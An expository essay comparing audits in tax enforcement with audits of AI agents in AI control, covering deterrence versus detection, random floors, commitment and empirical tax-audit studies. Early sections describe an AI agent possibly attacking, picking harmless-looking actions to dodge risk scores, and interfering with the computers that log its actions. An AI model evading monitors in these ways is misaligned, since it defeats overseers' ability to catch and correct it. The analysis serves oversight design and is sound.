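# Deterrence and detection as aims of audits in tax enforcement and AI oversight

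## What an audit can be for

An audit is a costly check that reveals, with some reliability, whether a rule was broken in a particular case. Tax agencies audit returns, customs services test their own officers for drugs, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit nuclear plants to verify that states keep their promises about peaceful use. None of them can check everything. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) surveys the economic theory of how regulators, tax auditors, police and prosecutors should detect and punish people who break legal rules.

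A check can deter people who expect it from breaking a rule, and it can uncover violations that have already happened. The IAEA claims both benefits for its inspections, describing them as a warning system and a deterrent, since a state that diverts material risks early detection. The two benefits often go together, but not always, and how far they diverge depends on the setting.

Suppose two auditors can each check 20 cases out of 1,000. The first works for a tax agency, and her cases are the returns of 1,000 people who will file again next year. The second oversees an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own by running code, sending messages and so on. His cases are 1,000 of the agent's actions, one of which may be an attack, meaning a deliberate attempt to do damage. He works in AI control, a field of safety research in which people assume a model may act against its developers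 and look for ways to contain it if it does. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this approach from giving the system the aims its developers intend.

### Rules for choosing cases

The audit budget is the number or share of cases an auditor can check, here 20 cases or 2%. The simplest way to use it is a uniform random audit, which gives every case the same 2% chance of being checked. In a targeted audit, the chance depends on a signal about the case, such as a risk score. Suppose the overseer of the AI agent has a score that places an attack among the 100 most suspicious actions four times out of five. If he picks all 20 checks at random from those 100, his chance of checking the attack rises from 2% to 16%.

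That gain assumes that the attacker doesn't try to avoid a suspicious score. An adaptive violator, someone who knows or can learn the audit rule and chooses where, when or whether to violate in response, would pick an action that looks harmless and face no risk. The overseer can guard against this with a random floor, a minimum chance of a check that applies to every case whatever its signal. Drawing five checks from all 1,000 actions gives a floor of 0.5%. With the other 15 still aimed at the suspicious 100, the overseer's chance of catching an unwary attacker falls only to about 12%, but the floor gives little protection against an adaptive one.

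An auditor also has to decide whether to commit, which means fixing a rule in advance and following it even when checks find nothing. McCubbin (2004), in *Optimal Tax Enforcement*, a review written at the US Treasury, explains why this is hard for tax agencies. Once the threat of an audit has made people report honestly, auditing them looks like a waste of money, yet if the agency stops, the threat was empty. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, assume commitment from the start. They propose modelling AI oversight as a game in which a defender commits to a plan, possibly a random one, for allocating limited checks, and an attacker observes the plan before choosing a target. They admit that attackers will rarely see the whole plan, but argue that a rule that works despite a partial leak will probably work under milder conditions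 too.

### Two objectives

The tax auditor mainly wants people to pay. Write v for the chance that a given case contains a violation, which may depend on the audit rule, and h for the harm that the violation would do. The deterrence objective is to choose the rule, within the budget, that makes the total expected harm of the violations still committed as small as possible:

minimise h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h₁₀₀₀v₁₀₀₀

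If all violations are equally harmful, this aim means having as few of them as possible. Catching someone matters only to the extent that the prospect of being caught changes what people do.

The overseer of the AI agent wants to find the attack if there is one. The detection objective is to choose the rule that gives the best chance of catching a violation that someone has committed, and catching it in time:

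maximise Pr(at least one catch before the harm is done)

The timing of an audit affects what it can achieve. A tax audit two years after the return can still end in a bill and a fine, and the taxpayer knew that when filing. An overseer who reads an AI system's log two years after an attack learns something, but the damage has already happened.

An outcome objective gives credit for both preventing and catching violations. McCubbin reviews other goals that auditors pursue, such as raising the most revenue, making the fewest errors and being equally accurate about everyone, and notes that none of them maximizes social welfare in general. One reason is that an audit also imposes costs on the person audited, which an agency seeking only revenue ignores.

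### The chance of at least one catch

Suppose there are k violations and the auditor checks each one independently with probability p. Suppose also that a check always reveals a violation. A single violation escapes with probability 1 − p. All k escape with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of at least one catch is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At the 2% rate that both auditors can manage, the chance of catching at least one violation is 2% if there is one violation, about 33% if there are 20 and about 98% if there are 200. (An auditor who draws exactly 20 cases out of 1,000 does very slightly better with 20 or 200 violations, at 33.5% and 98.9%, because the draws are not quite independent.) In all three cases, the auditor still catches 2% of the violations on average.

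Under this formula, catching a single violation takes many more checks than catching at least one of several. If 1,000 cases include 20 violations, about 34 random checks give an even chance of catching at least one, but if they include only one violation, it takes 500 checks. Unreliable checks lower the chance further, since p is then the chance of a check multiplied by the chance that the check works. If the auditor misses half of the violations in the cases she checks, the 33% chance of catching at least one drops to 18%.

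The formula treats k as given. For an auditor whose aim is deterrence, k is the very thing that the audit rule should change.

### What a hit rate of zero means

The hit rate is the share of checks that find a violation. Outsiders are probably more likely to ask for it than for any other figure, but it can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose 200 of 1,000 taxpayers could each save $1,000 by cheating, and the other 800 would never cheat. The 200 cheat whenever that saving exceeds the expected penalty, which is the probability of being caught multiplied by the loss if caught. With a 2% audit rate and a loss of $30,000, the expected penalty is $600, so all 200 cheat. The auditor's 20 random checks find about four of them, a hit rate of 20%, and she has a 98% chance of catching at least one. If the loss rises to $60,000 the next year, the expected penalty becomes $1,200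 and nobody cheats. The audits have then fully achieved the aim of deterrence, although the hit rate and the auditor's chance of catching anyone have both fallen to zero.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered much the same point in *Treasury Employees v. Von Raab* (1989). The Customs Service required a drug test of employees seeking certain sensitive posts. The employees argued that the programme was unjustified, partly because no more than 5 of 3,600 had tested positive, according to their lawyer. The majority disagreed and compared the tests with airport screening, which in 15 years had covered more than 9.5 billion passengers and found 42,000 firearms. The Court reasoned that when the government wants to deter very dangerous conduct, a low incidence of it is better seen as "a hallmark of success".

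In June 2025, by contrast, the US Department of Homeland Security applied the detection objective and treated a zero as a failure. It closed Quiet Skies, a programme that monitored air travellers and cost $200 million a year. The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program* reports that one of the department's reasons was that the programme had not stopped a single terrorist attack. The department also alleged political misuse.

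The number alone doesn't justify either inference, because few or no finds may mean that the checks deterred violators, that there were none to begin with, or that the checks missed them. The customs employees reasonably pointed out that the Service had not started testing in response to any known drug problem, so the count might have been just as low without the programme.

How much an auditor learns from finding no violations depends on how many she is worried about. If 200 of the 1,000 taxpayers were cheating, 20 random checks would all come up clean less than 2% of the time, so finding no cheating is good evidence that fewer than 1 in 5 cheat, though it doesn't show why. The overseer of the AI agent, who is worried about a single attack, learns almost nothing. If he initially thought an attack was 50% likely, 20 clean random checks should lower his estimate to about 49.5%.

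### Trading probability for penalty

In the invented example, doubling the penalty stopped all the cheating without any extra checks. The auditor could have produced the same expected penalty of $1,200 by keeping the penalty at $30,000 and checking 40 returns, at twice the cost. The economist Gary Becker's classic treatment of this trade-off, first published in 1968 and republished as Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. The number of offences then depends on the probability of conviction, p, and the punishment, f, among other things.

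If offenders are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about the average result, only the product of the chance of punishment, p, and the penalty, f, matters. Halving p and doubling f does not change the number of offences or the harm they do, but it saves the state money on police and courts. The same reasoning supports further cuts, so the cheapest policy is to push p towards zero and raise f as high as necessary. The case is stronger for offenders who dislike risk, because a small chance of a ruinous penalty frightens them more than a larger chance of a moderate one.

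Becker did not think this described most serious crime. He cited estimates for seven felonies in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of punishment, which in his model means that offenders on balance like risk. For such people, offsetting a cut in p takes a more than proportionate rise in f, and the best policy keeps both at moderate levels. He also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh, so raising f can itself lower p. McCubbin adds objections from the tax literature that many people think a penalty should fit the offence, and that some underreporting is an honest mistake, which a huge fine punishes without deterring.

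These objections limit how far the trade can go, but an auditor who wants fewer violations can still make it within those limits. The trade is not available for detection, because the detection formula contains p and k but no penalty. For a given number of violations, a heavier penalty does not change the chance of catching one.

### How the two settings differ

Both auditors have 1,000 cases and 20 checks, and the resemblance more or less ends there.

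| | Tax auditor | Overseer of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Players on the other side | 1,000 people, most of them deciding separately | One model, which chooses all 1,000 actions |
| Repetition | Everyone files again next year | Possibly a single attack, with no second round |
| Penalties | Back taxes and fines, sometimes prison | No fines; the developer can retrain, restrict or withdraw the model |
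| Harm of each violation | Small beside total revenue | Possibly very large, and possibly irreversible |
| Worth of one catch | Money from one taxpayer, and perhaps a warning to others | Evidence about the model itself, and so about every copy of it |

Tax audits and AI audits also differ in how much the audited party can interfere with them. A taxpayer may hide income or keep poor records, but can seldom influence how the agency picks returns. An AI agent may work on the same computers that record its actions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities, separates ordinary monitoring from the control of very capable systems that may actively undermine attempts to control them.

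## Income tax returns: audit rules designed to deter

Much of the theory of deterrent audits comes from income tax, where a taxpayer files a return and the agency then decides whether to check it. *Income tax evasion* (Allingham and Sandmo, 1972) applies Becker's view of crime to a taxpayer who knows the tax rate, the penalty and the chance of an audit, and must decide how much income to declare. Hiding income is a gamble that saves tax if the agency doesn't check the return and brings a penalty if it does.

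### The audit rate that stops evasion

Let t be the tax that a person saves by hiding some income, and π the penalty that she pays on top of the tax if an auditor finds it. With probability 1 − p nobody checks, and she is better off than an honest taxpayer by t. With probability p she pays the tax after all and is worse off by π. If she is risk neutral, cheating gains her nothing when

(1 − p)t − pπ ≤ 0, which means p ≥ t/(t + π)

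With a 30% tax and a penalty of 75% of the unpaid tax, a taxpayer who hides $100 of income saves $30 if she isn't audited, and pays the $30 plus a $22.50 penalty if she is. The audit rate needed to deter her is therefore 30/52.50, or about 57%. When the penalty is a fixed share f of the unpaid tax, the required audit rate is 1/(1 + f), regardless of the tax rate. For an audit rate of 2% to be enough, the penalty would have to be 49 times the unpaid tax.

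A cautious person hides less income, but at any uniform audit rate below 57% she still hides some, because the risk in hiding the first few dollars is too small to deter her. Caution matters more if she must hide either a large amount or nothing. For example, an audit rate of about 53% keeps someone honest if she earns $100,000, can declare either all or half of it, and values every 1% change in her after-tax income equally. Tax agencies audit far fewer returns than this, so the formula alone cannot explain why most people pay.

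### Checking only the low reports

Allingham and Sandmo assumed that every taxpayer had the same fixed chance of an audit. But an auditor sees the return before deciding whether to audit it, and Caballé and Panadés (2002) point out in *Uncertainty and Taxpayer Compliance* that she has no obvious reason to ignore it.

Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, compared random audits with a cutoff rule, under which the agency audits everyone who reports less than a certain income and nobody who reports more. They found that random audits never do better than the best cutoff rule. Under that rule, people who earn less than the cutoff report honestly because they are certain to be audited. People who earn more report the cutoff and pay tax only on that amount, so the agency audits only honest people. McCubbin notes that the result depends on taxpayers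 being risk-neutral, and that random audits may raise more money from people who dislike risk.

An example with two income levels shows how the agency can deter cheating with fewer audits. Of 1,000 taxpayers, 500 earn $100,000 and 500 earn $50,000. The tax is 30%, so a high earner who reports $50,000 saves $15,000 but, if audited, must pay that amount plus a penalty of $11,250. If the agency audited returns uniformly at random, it would have to check 57% of them, about 571, to keep the high earners honest. But nobody gains by overstating income, so the agency doesn't need to audit returns that report $100,000. It can check 57% of the low reports instead. A high earner who considers reporting $50,000 still faces a 57% chance of an audit and stays honest, so the agency needs only 286 audits.

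All 286 people the agency audits earn $50,000 and reported that amount, so the hit rate is zero and will remain zero as long as the rule deters underreporting. The agency also does not need to audit a minimum share of high reports at random, because in this example a high report cannot be a violation.

A strict cutoff rule would check all 500 low reports. Checking only 57% of them is closer to a later result by Sanchez and Sobel (1993), which McCubbin summarises. In their model, an agency that maximises revenue audits the lowest reports at exactly the rate 1/(1 + f), a middle group less often and the top group never. The agency lets everyone in the middle and top groups understate their income, because keeping them fully honest would cost more than it would bring in.

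### Certain checks or random ones

The question of whether to check every low report or only some had already come up in finance. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) considered a borrower whose income the lender can learn only through a costly audit. He first assumed that, for each possible income, the contract must either require an audit or rule one out. Without an audit, the payment cannot depend on income that only the borrower knows, so it must be fixed. The borrower will submit to an audit only if he then pays less than that fixed sum, even counting the cost of the audit. The best contract under these conditions looks like ordinary debt. The borrower pays a fixed amount when he does well, and defaults and is audited when he does badly, which Townsend compared to bankruptcy.

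So Townsend found that checks should be certain because his model had not allowed random ones. Later in the same paper he dropped this restriction and showed, for a borrower with two possible incomes, that random checks can be better for both sides. Suppose the borrower has either $100 or $20. He owes $50, or everything he has if that is less, and he loses everything if the lender catches him lying. The lender does not need to audit every claim to have only $20, because a rich liar would then lose $100 for certain, when honesty would have cost him $50. If the lender audits a share p of these claims, lying costs a rich borrower 20(1 − p) + 100p dollars on average. That reaches $50 when p is 37.5%, so the lender can skip five audits in eight.

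Random audits don't deter someone who has nothing to lose by lying. A borrower who has $30 and owes all of it loses no more by being caught than by being honest, so any chance of keeping $10 by claiming to have $20 is worth taking. He will be honest only if an audit is certain. The tax in Reinganum and Wilde's main model had this form, since everyone owed the same fixed sum, or everything they had if they had less. Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025) prove in *Tight Samurai Accountant* that, for risk-neutral taxpayers whose incomes can take any value in a range, an efficient scheme avoids random audits only if payments follow this debt-like pattern.

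Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, let the agency choose the whole tax schedule as well as the audits. They kept the assumptions of risk neutrality and commitment, and assumed that nobody can pay more than they own. This cap rules out Becker's cheapest deterrent, a ruinous penalty imposed with a tiny probability. In their efficient schemes, the chance of an audit falls as reported wealth rises, the highest report is never audited, and the agency usually chooses at random which to audit among at least some of the reports in between.

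They also found that the agency should give a rebate to people it audits and finds honest. In the example with two income levels, if the agency takes a liar's entire income, the harshest penalty the cap allows, it has to audit 17.6% of low reports to keep high earners honest. If it also raises the tax on low earners from $15,000 to $17,647 and refunds the full amount to anyone who passes an audit, a 15% audit rate is enough. Low earners still pay $15,000 on average, but lying costs more because a liar never gets the refund.

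The rebate reduces the number of audits needed, but a legislature seems unlikely to adopt it. In *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 Caltech magazine article, Border himself doubted that it would be fair for the government to "throw the dice" and pay some honest people but not others.

Mookherjee and Png (1989) generalized the case for random audits. As McCubbin describes their model, people dislike risk and the government cares about their welfare as well as its revenue. The best audit rate is then below 100% for every report, and it can be zero only for people who already pay the maximum. Intuitively, a government that cares about welfare leaves every honest person with something, so anyone who lies has something to lose, and an audit rate below 100% is enough to deter them.

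All these models assume that audits are never wrong. *Disputes, debt, and equity* (2019) drops that assumption for loans. If an audit can wrongly find against honest borrowers, they too prefer small penalties, and the case for random checks weakens when audits are cheap. Small penalties matter because the deterrent audit rate, t/(t + π), rises towards 100% as π shrinks towards zero.

### Adding a signal of true income

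Using the income reported on a return as a signal cut the audits in the two-income example from 571 to 286, and a second signal can cut them further. Suppose employers send the agency wage statements proving that 250 of the 500 low earners earn $50,000, and no high earner can get such a statement. The agency can then skip those 250 and audit 57% of the remaining low reports. A high earner who lies still faces a 57% chance of an audit, so deterrence is as strong as before.

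| Audit rule | Audits needed to keep all high earners honest |
|---|---|
| 57% of all returns | 571 |
| Every low report | 500 |
| 57% of low reports | 286 |
| 57% of low reports that the signal has not cleared | 143 |

Targeting therefore serves deterrence as well as detection. The audits find nothing with or without the signal, but the signal halves their cost by avoiding audits of people who could not have been lying.

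The saving depends on whether high earners can look innocent. Suppose the signal would also clear one high earner in ten. If high earners can't tell in advance whom it will clear, the agency only has to raise its audit rate for the low reports that aren't cleared to about 63%, which takes 159 audits. If they can tell, the 50 who would be cleared will cheat unless the agency also audits 57% of the cleared low reports, which brings the total back to 286 and eliminates the saving. When violators adapt and know their own scores, the minimum rate of random audits has to be as high as the deterrent rate itself.

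Signals also affect who bears the burden of enforcement. Under a simple cutoff rule, only low earners face audits and only high earners get away with understating their income. Scotchmer (1987), whose work McCubbin reviews, suggested sorting taxpayers into classes by a characteristic correlated with income. The agency would still audit the lowest reports within each class, but would set a higher cutoff in the richer classes. Macho-Stadler and Perez-Castrillo (2000), in *Auditing with Signals*, found that with a free signal of true income, the rule that raises the most revenue can favour low earners instead.

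The agency also needs to know where audits work. If auditors find hidden income only some of the time, the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that it succeeds has to reach 57% to deter people from hiding it. At this penalty, even auditing everyone won't deter people from hiding cash income that auditors find less than 57% of the time. *Optimal Auditing with Heterogeneous Income* (Macho-Stadler and Perez-Castrillo, 1997) shows that a bigger audit budget can then lead more people to hide everything they can. The agency uses the extra money to raise the cutoff. Some people who used to report the old cutoff to avoid an audit find the tax on the new one too high, so they report the minimum and risk an audit.

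Targeting is most useful when the budget is small. At a 75% penalty, 20 audits spread over 1,000 people deter nobody. If the agency instead uses all 20 on a group of 35, such as the dentists in one town, each has a 57% chance of being audited, and the high earners among them pay the tax they owe.

A tax agency can also use a taxpayer's record as a signal. McCubbin describes a scheme by Greenberg (1984) with three groups. People in group 1 cheat, and those the agency catches move to group 2. People in group 2 stay honest because they move to group 1 if an audit finds them honest, but to group 3 if it finds them cheating. The agency audits everyone in group 3 every year, permanently. Nobody enters group 3, and the agency can make group 1 as small as it likes. By the formula in McCubbin's review, 20 audits a year could hold the number of cheaters among 1,000 people to 35.

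However, the other 965 people would each face an audit only about once a century, so the threat of group 3 would deter only someone extraordinarily patient. The threat would also fail if everyone cheated at once, because the agency could not afford to audit them all.

### When the agency cannot commit

All of these rules require the agency to commit to them, and its incentive to abandon them can be large. If each audit costs $2,000, the agency in the two-income example could save $572,000 by skipping its 286 fruitless audits. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, argued that taxpayers would not believe such "empty threats". In their model, the agency makes no commitment. It reads the returns first and audits only when it expects the tax and penalties to cover the cost.

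Under these conditions full honesty cannot last, because the agency would stop checking. Universal cheating cannot last either, because half of the low reports would then be false and the agency would gain by checking them all. The outcome lies in between, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour. Catching a high earner brings in $26,250, so audits break even when 7.6% of low reports are false, which means about 41 cheats. High earners are indifferent between cheating and honesty only if the agency checks 57% of low reports.

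| | Agency keeps its promise | Agency decides after reading the returns |
|---|---|---|
| High earners who cheat | 0 | 41 |
| Audits | 286 | 309 |
| Cheats whom the agency catches | 0 | 24 |
| Hit rate | 0% | 7.6% |
| Revenue after audit costs | $21.93 million | $21.88 million |

The agency that cannot commit to an audit rule finds cheating in a larger share of its audits. But it does worse on every measure that matters to an auditor who aims to deter: it carries out more audits, allows more cheating and ends up with slightly less money.

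In the model, if the cost of an audit doubles from $2,000 to $4,000, the agency still checks 57% of low reports, but the number of cheats rises to about 90, because more of the reports must be false before checking them pays. The number of people willing to cheat doesn't affect how many do, as long as it is large enough. When an audit costs $2,000, about 41 high earners cheat, whether 200 or all 500 of them would do so if it paid.

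If fewer than 41 would cheat, however, false reports are so rare that an audit costs more than it recovers on average. The agency then audits no one, and everyone willing to cheat does so. An auditor who has to justify each check by what she expects it to find will not check when violators are rare.

Even an agency that sincerely promises to audit needs the money to follow through. Suppose the agency can afford 300 audits and spends them all on low reports. If all the high earners are honest, there are 500 low reports and each has a 60% chance of an audit, which is enough to keep people honest. If they all cheat, there are 1,000 low reports, the chance drops to 30%, and cheating pays. Widespread honesty and widespread cheating can therefore each sustain themselves. To guarantee a 57% chance whatever people do, the agency would need funds for 571 audits, although it would carry out only 286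 if everyone believed the promise and reported honestly.

Graetz and colleagues found that if an agency can't commit to an audit policy in advance and can't afford enough audits, everyone willing to cheat generally does. They thought this drastic result came mostly from having only two income levels in the model. Reinganum and Wilde's 1986 companion model has a range of incomes, so people can choose how much to hide, and a tight audit budget makes them hide somewhat more. Everyone understates their income, but the rich do so by less than the poor. If the rich hid more, the agency would want to shift its audits towards them.

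The commitment problem is less serious if taxpayers can tell whether the agency has kept its word. Reinganum and Wilde argued that they cannot, and that no higher authority could force the agency to follow through. McCubbin replies that if an agency promises to audit everyone in a group, any member who hears nothing knows that it broke the promise. The US Internal Revenue Service also publishes its average audit rates. Her first point gives auditing everyone in a group an advantage that the theory of efficient audits leaves out, because a low earner who is not audited under a 57% rule learns almost nothing about whether the agency is following it.

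Some checks cost so little that a tax agency does not need to promise to carry them out. The Internal Revenue Service, for example, automatically compares returns with the wages that employers report, and the Caltech article describes this programme as the closest the agency comes to committing in advance.

Another remedy is to give the decision to somebody with different incentives. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, show that a government that cannot commit to an audit policy can do as well as one that can, if it hands the policy to a manager and ties the manager's pay to publicly observable totals. In McCubbin's description, those totals are audit spending and fines collected, and the pay scheme makes the planned audits worth carrying out even after honest returns have come in. She asks why a government that cannot stick to an audit plan should be able to stick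 to a pay scheme. Melumad and Mookherjee answer that legislators find it hard to interfere with officials outside the budget process.

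## Income tax audits in practice: money found and compliance induced

In the models, an audit programme that finds nothing can still be worth its cost. A real tax agency can count the money its auditors recover, but it has to estimate how much less people would have paid without the audits. It needs that estimate to tell whether it gains more from finding violations or from preventing them.

Conference slides from the Tax Policy Center (2023) show how Australia's tax office divides the revenue from audits. The "audit yield" is what auditors recover. The "direct flow-on" is the extra tax that audited people pay in later years, an effect economists call specific deterrence. The "indirect flow-on" is the extra tax from people who were not audited, an effect economists call general deterrence. Both deterrence terms are a little too strong, since someone who pays more after an audit may have learned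 the rules rather than been deterred.

### What people pay after an audit

*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) covers in-person audits of individuals by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). For tax years 2010 to 2014, each dollar spent on these audits initially brought in $2.17 overall and $3.20 for people between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of income. The paper's 2023 draft gives $0.96 for the bottom half and $6.29 for the top 0.1%. An audit of someone in the top 0.1% cost more than one in the bottom half ($15,170 against $5,218), but it recovered far more.

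These are averages, but an agency considering expansion needs to know what one more audit would bring in. The IRS cut its audit rate by 40% over the period, and revenue per hour of auditing stayed about the same. It would have risen if the agency had dropped its least productive audits first, so restoring the lost audits would probably bring in about as much per audit as the existing ones. Each would also cost less than the current average, because about 27% of the agency's audit costs are fixed. For the bottom half, this raises the initial return on an extra dollar from $0.96 to $1.31.

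Boning and colleagues measured later payments using audits that the IRS had assigned at random for research. They compared the audited people with similar unaudited people over 14 years. The extra tax the audited group paid in that time was worth at least three times what the audits had initially recovered. Including this later tax, an extra dollar spent auditing people with below-median incomes yields $5, and an extra dollar spent auditing people above the 90th percentile yields more than $12.

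On these figures, the IRS gains about three times as much from later compliance as from what its auditors find. An agency that counted only the money its auditors found would conclude that its average audit in the bottom half loses money.

The weakest step is applying a multiple measured in random audits to IRS audits, which are mostly targeted. Løyland, Raaum and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits*, point out that people picked at random may respond differently from people picked because they look suspicious, especially if the agency tells them the choice was random. Their study of wage earners in Norway allows a direct comparison.

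In 2013, the Norwegian Tax Administration identified about 300,000 people who had claimed large deductions and audited a random 15,000 of them by correspondence. It used the results to train a machine-learning model that uses about 50 characteristics to predict how likely an auditor is to reject someone's deductions. The next year, it audited everyone whose predicted risk was above a cutoff. Løyland and colleagues compared people just above the cutoff with similar people just below it, whom the agency had not audited.

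The random audits reduced the deductions people claimed by about 2,100 kroner in each of the next two years. The targeted audits at the cutoff reduced them by about 10,900 kroner in the following year, about five times as much, but the auditors had also rejected much larger claims there. As a share of the amount rejected, the reduction in the next year's claims was 47% for the random audits and 45% for the targeted ones. This supports Boning and colleagues' assumption that the multiple carries over from random to targeted audits, at least for audits by mail in Norway.

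The Norwegian multiple is smaller than the American one. The published version of the study, *Evaluating compliance gains of expanding tax enforcement* (Løyland, Raaum and colleagues, 2024), estimates that the change in behaviour over three years is worth about as much as the audit itself recovered. An August 2019 draft by Løyland and colleagues, which followed the randomly audited group for four years, found that later compliance brought in more than the audit. The length of the follow-up probably explains much of the gap with the American estimate, since a multiple of three over 14 years averages only a little over 20% of the audit's recovery per year.

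In the Norwegian data, specific deterrence depends on detection. Most people whose deductions the auditors accepted never learned that anyone had checked, so the audit could not have changed what they did next. When people do know they were audited, an audit that finds nothing may even make them less compliant. Løyland and colleagues cite Gemmell and Ratto (2012), who found that people caught by random audits became more compliant, while people who passed became less so. Some of those who passed may have been evading tax and learned that auditors could miss it.

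Another possible reason is the "bomb-crater effect", in which people think a second audit is unlikely soon after the first. Studies of random audits of individuals typically find large gains in compliance, which are hard to reconcile with this effect, but a study of firms found a pattern consistent with it.

An agency can also change behaviour without detecting anything. Kotsadam, Løyland and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing compliance effects and costs of hard and soft tax enforcement*, studied Norwegians with high deductions whom the agency randomly assigned either to an audit or to a letter encouraging them to reconsider their claims. The audit reduced deductions five times as much as the letter but cost about five times as much, so the letter, which involved no check, achieved about the same reduction per krone.

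Both the money found and the change in later returns are imperfect measures of evasion. *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* examines mail audits of people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a US benefit for low earners. Many lost the credit because they did not reply or did not send enough evidence, which doesn't prove that they were ineligible. In later years, audited people were less likely to claim the credit or to file a return. Some may have stopped making false claims, but others may have given up money they were entitled to.

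### People whom nobody audited

Between 2008 and 2014, as its budget shrank, the IRS reduced the share of individual returns it audited from about 1% to 0.5%. Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *The Comprehensive General Indirect Effect of Auditing Individual Income Tax Returns*, used the decline to estimate general deterrence. They tested whether random audits had uncovered less misreporting among people whose type of return had faced a higher audit rate three years earlier. They chose the three-year lag because many audits begin two or three years after filing, and news of them takes time to spread.

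They estimate that a dollar spent on audits recovered $3.40 directly and brought in another $4.90 to $20 from the general population. The indirect gain is about 1.4 to 6 times the direct one. The cuts from 2009 to 2012 saved $211 million in audit costs, but they estimate the cuts lost the government at least $1.8 billion in revenue.

The size of the indirect gain is much less certain than the range may suggest. The $20 figure relies on a relationship estimated only from 2011 to 2015, and the gain falls to about $3 with a two-year lag instead of three. The method relies on changes over time and does not control separately for each year, so the effect of another nationwide change, such as the recovery from recession, could be mistaken for an effect of audits. There is better evidence that general deterrence exists. Plumley and colleagues review narrower studies in which people became more compliant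 after the IRS visited or audited someone who used the same tax preparer.

Plumley and colleagues suspect that taxpayers responded to higher audit rates by becoming more honest on some lines of the return and less honest on others, as an adaptive violator would. When the audit rate rose by one percentage point, people who had income from partnerships, capital gains or alimony understated it by about $450 less per return, but people also overstated their deductions and tax credits by about $95 more each. In the second half of the period, however, higher audit rates went with smaller overstatements of deductions.

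### What random audits can measure

Both American studies depend on the National Research Program, under which the IRS audits a random sample of returns, stratified by type. The agency selects most other returns for audit because something in them suggests a problem. Plumley and colleagues' largest comparison used about 140,000 research audits from ten tax years, or about 14,000 a year. That is far too few to deter taxpayers, but the programme's purpose is to provide information that targeted audits can't.

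Random audits show how much cheating the agency's risk scores miss. If the agency relied on the scores alone, it would never audit a group of cheats wrongly rated as safe, and so would never discover the mistake. The IRS uses the results of random audits to update its selection rules and to estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall. The hit rate from targeted audits would be a poor basis for that estimate. In Norway, for example, auditors rejected deductions for 63% of people just above the risk cutoff, but for only 20% of the random sample.

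Random selection also provides a fair comparison group. People who claim unusually large deductions one year tend to claim less the next, even without an audit. In Norway, average claims among people not selected for a random audit fell from about 49,000 kroner to 36,000 in a single year. Claims among the audited fell by about 14,500 kroner. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed that whole drop to the audit, roughly seven times its real effect.

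Random selection doesn't make auditors better at finding hidden income, though. Plumley and colleagues warn that research audits may miss some of what high earners conceal, such as money in offshore accounts. If a random sample turns up no evasion of that kind, the auditors may simply have missed it.

### How the choice of goal changes who gets audited

An agency that wants to recover as much money as possible may audit different people than one that wants to encourage compliance in the general population. Plumley and colleagues' estimates by income show the difference.

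| Income of the people audited | Recovered per $1 of audit cost | Extra tax from the general population per $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | $2.10 | $3.30–13.20 |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | $2.90 | $4.10–23.80 |
| $200,000 to $400,000 | $3.10 | $10.30–45.50 |
| $400,000 and over | $8.90 | $7.30–23.00 |

Auditing the richest group recovers by far the most money, while auditing people who earn between $200,000 and $400,000 has the largest effect on the general population. The richest group's combined gain ranks first on the low estimates ($16.20 against $13.40) and second on the high ones ($31.90 against $48.60). Plumley and colleagues caution that these figures are averages and should not directly determine which case the IRS audits next, but they think counting indirect effects would probably change the mix of audits.

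In Norway, the choice between detection and deterrence matters more for deciding where to stop auditing than for deciding whom to audit first. The machine-learning score ranks people by how likely an auditor is to reject their deductions, so auditing from the highest score down produces a high hit rate. This order also suits an agency that wants to improve later compliance, because both the money found and the change in behaviour increase with the score.

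An audit costs about 1,330 kroner. For someone with a risk score of 0.4, it recovers about 1,120 kroner in tax, so it loses money if the agency counts only what it finds. But that person also pays about 1,010 kroner more over the next two years, which brings the total above the cost of the audit. Interpolating from Løyland and colleagues' estimates gives a break-even score of about 0.44 for money found alone and about 0.3 when two years of later compliance are included. The actual cutoff was at least 0.82, so on either basis the agency was auditing too few people to maximise its net revenue. A government that also cares about the burden on taxpayers would audit fewer people than the revenue-maximising number, particularly if many rejected claims are honest mistakes.

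### Inspectors and an algorithm in Senegal

A risk score may work less well where a tax agency has less data. In a field experiment in Senegal, reported in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), tax inspectors chose half of the country's annual audit programme and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. The algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place, detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. They also did not reduce corruption. Bachas and colleagues calculate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised the amount detected only moderately. They think the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data explain these results.

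The 47% figure comes from the latest version of the study. An earlier version by Bachas and colleagues put the shortfall at 89%, while Brockmeyer reported in a 2024 abstract that the two methods detected similar amounts. Before that, *How to target enforcement at scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2021) reported similar rates of evasion in both halves, but higher fines in the inspectors' half because the inspectors chose larger firms. The World Bank has since checked that the code and data reproduce the latest results, according to *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026). That makes a calculation error less likely, but the estimate has changed so much that it is still weak evidence about the size of the gap. The algorithm did not detect more than the inspectors in any of these versions.

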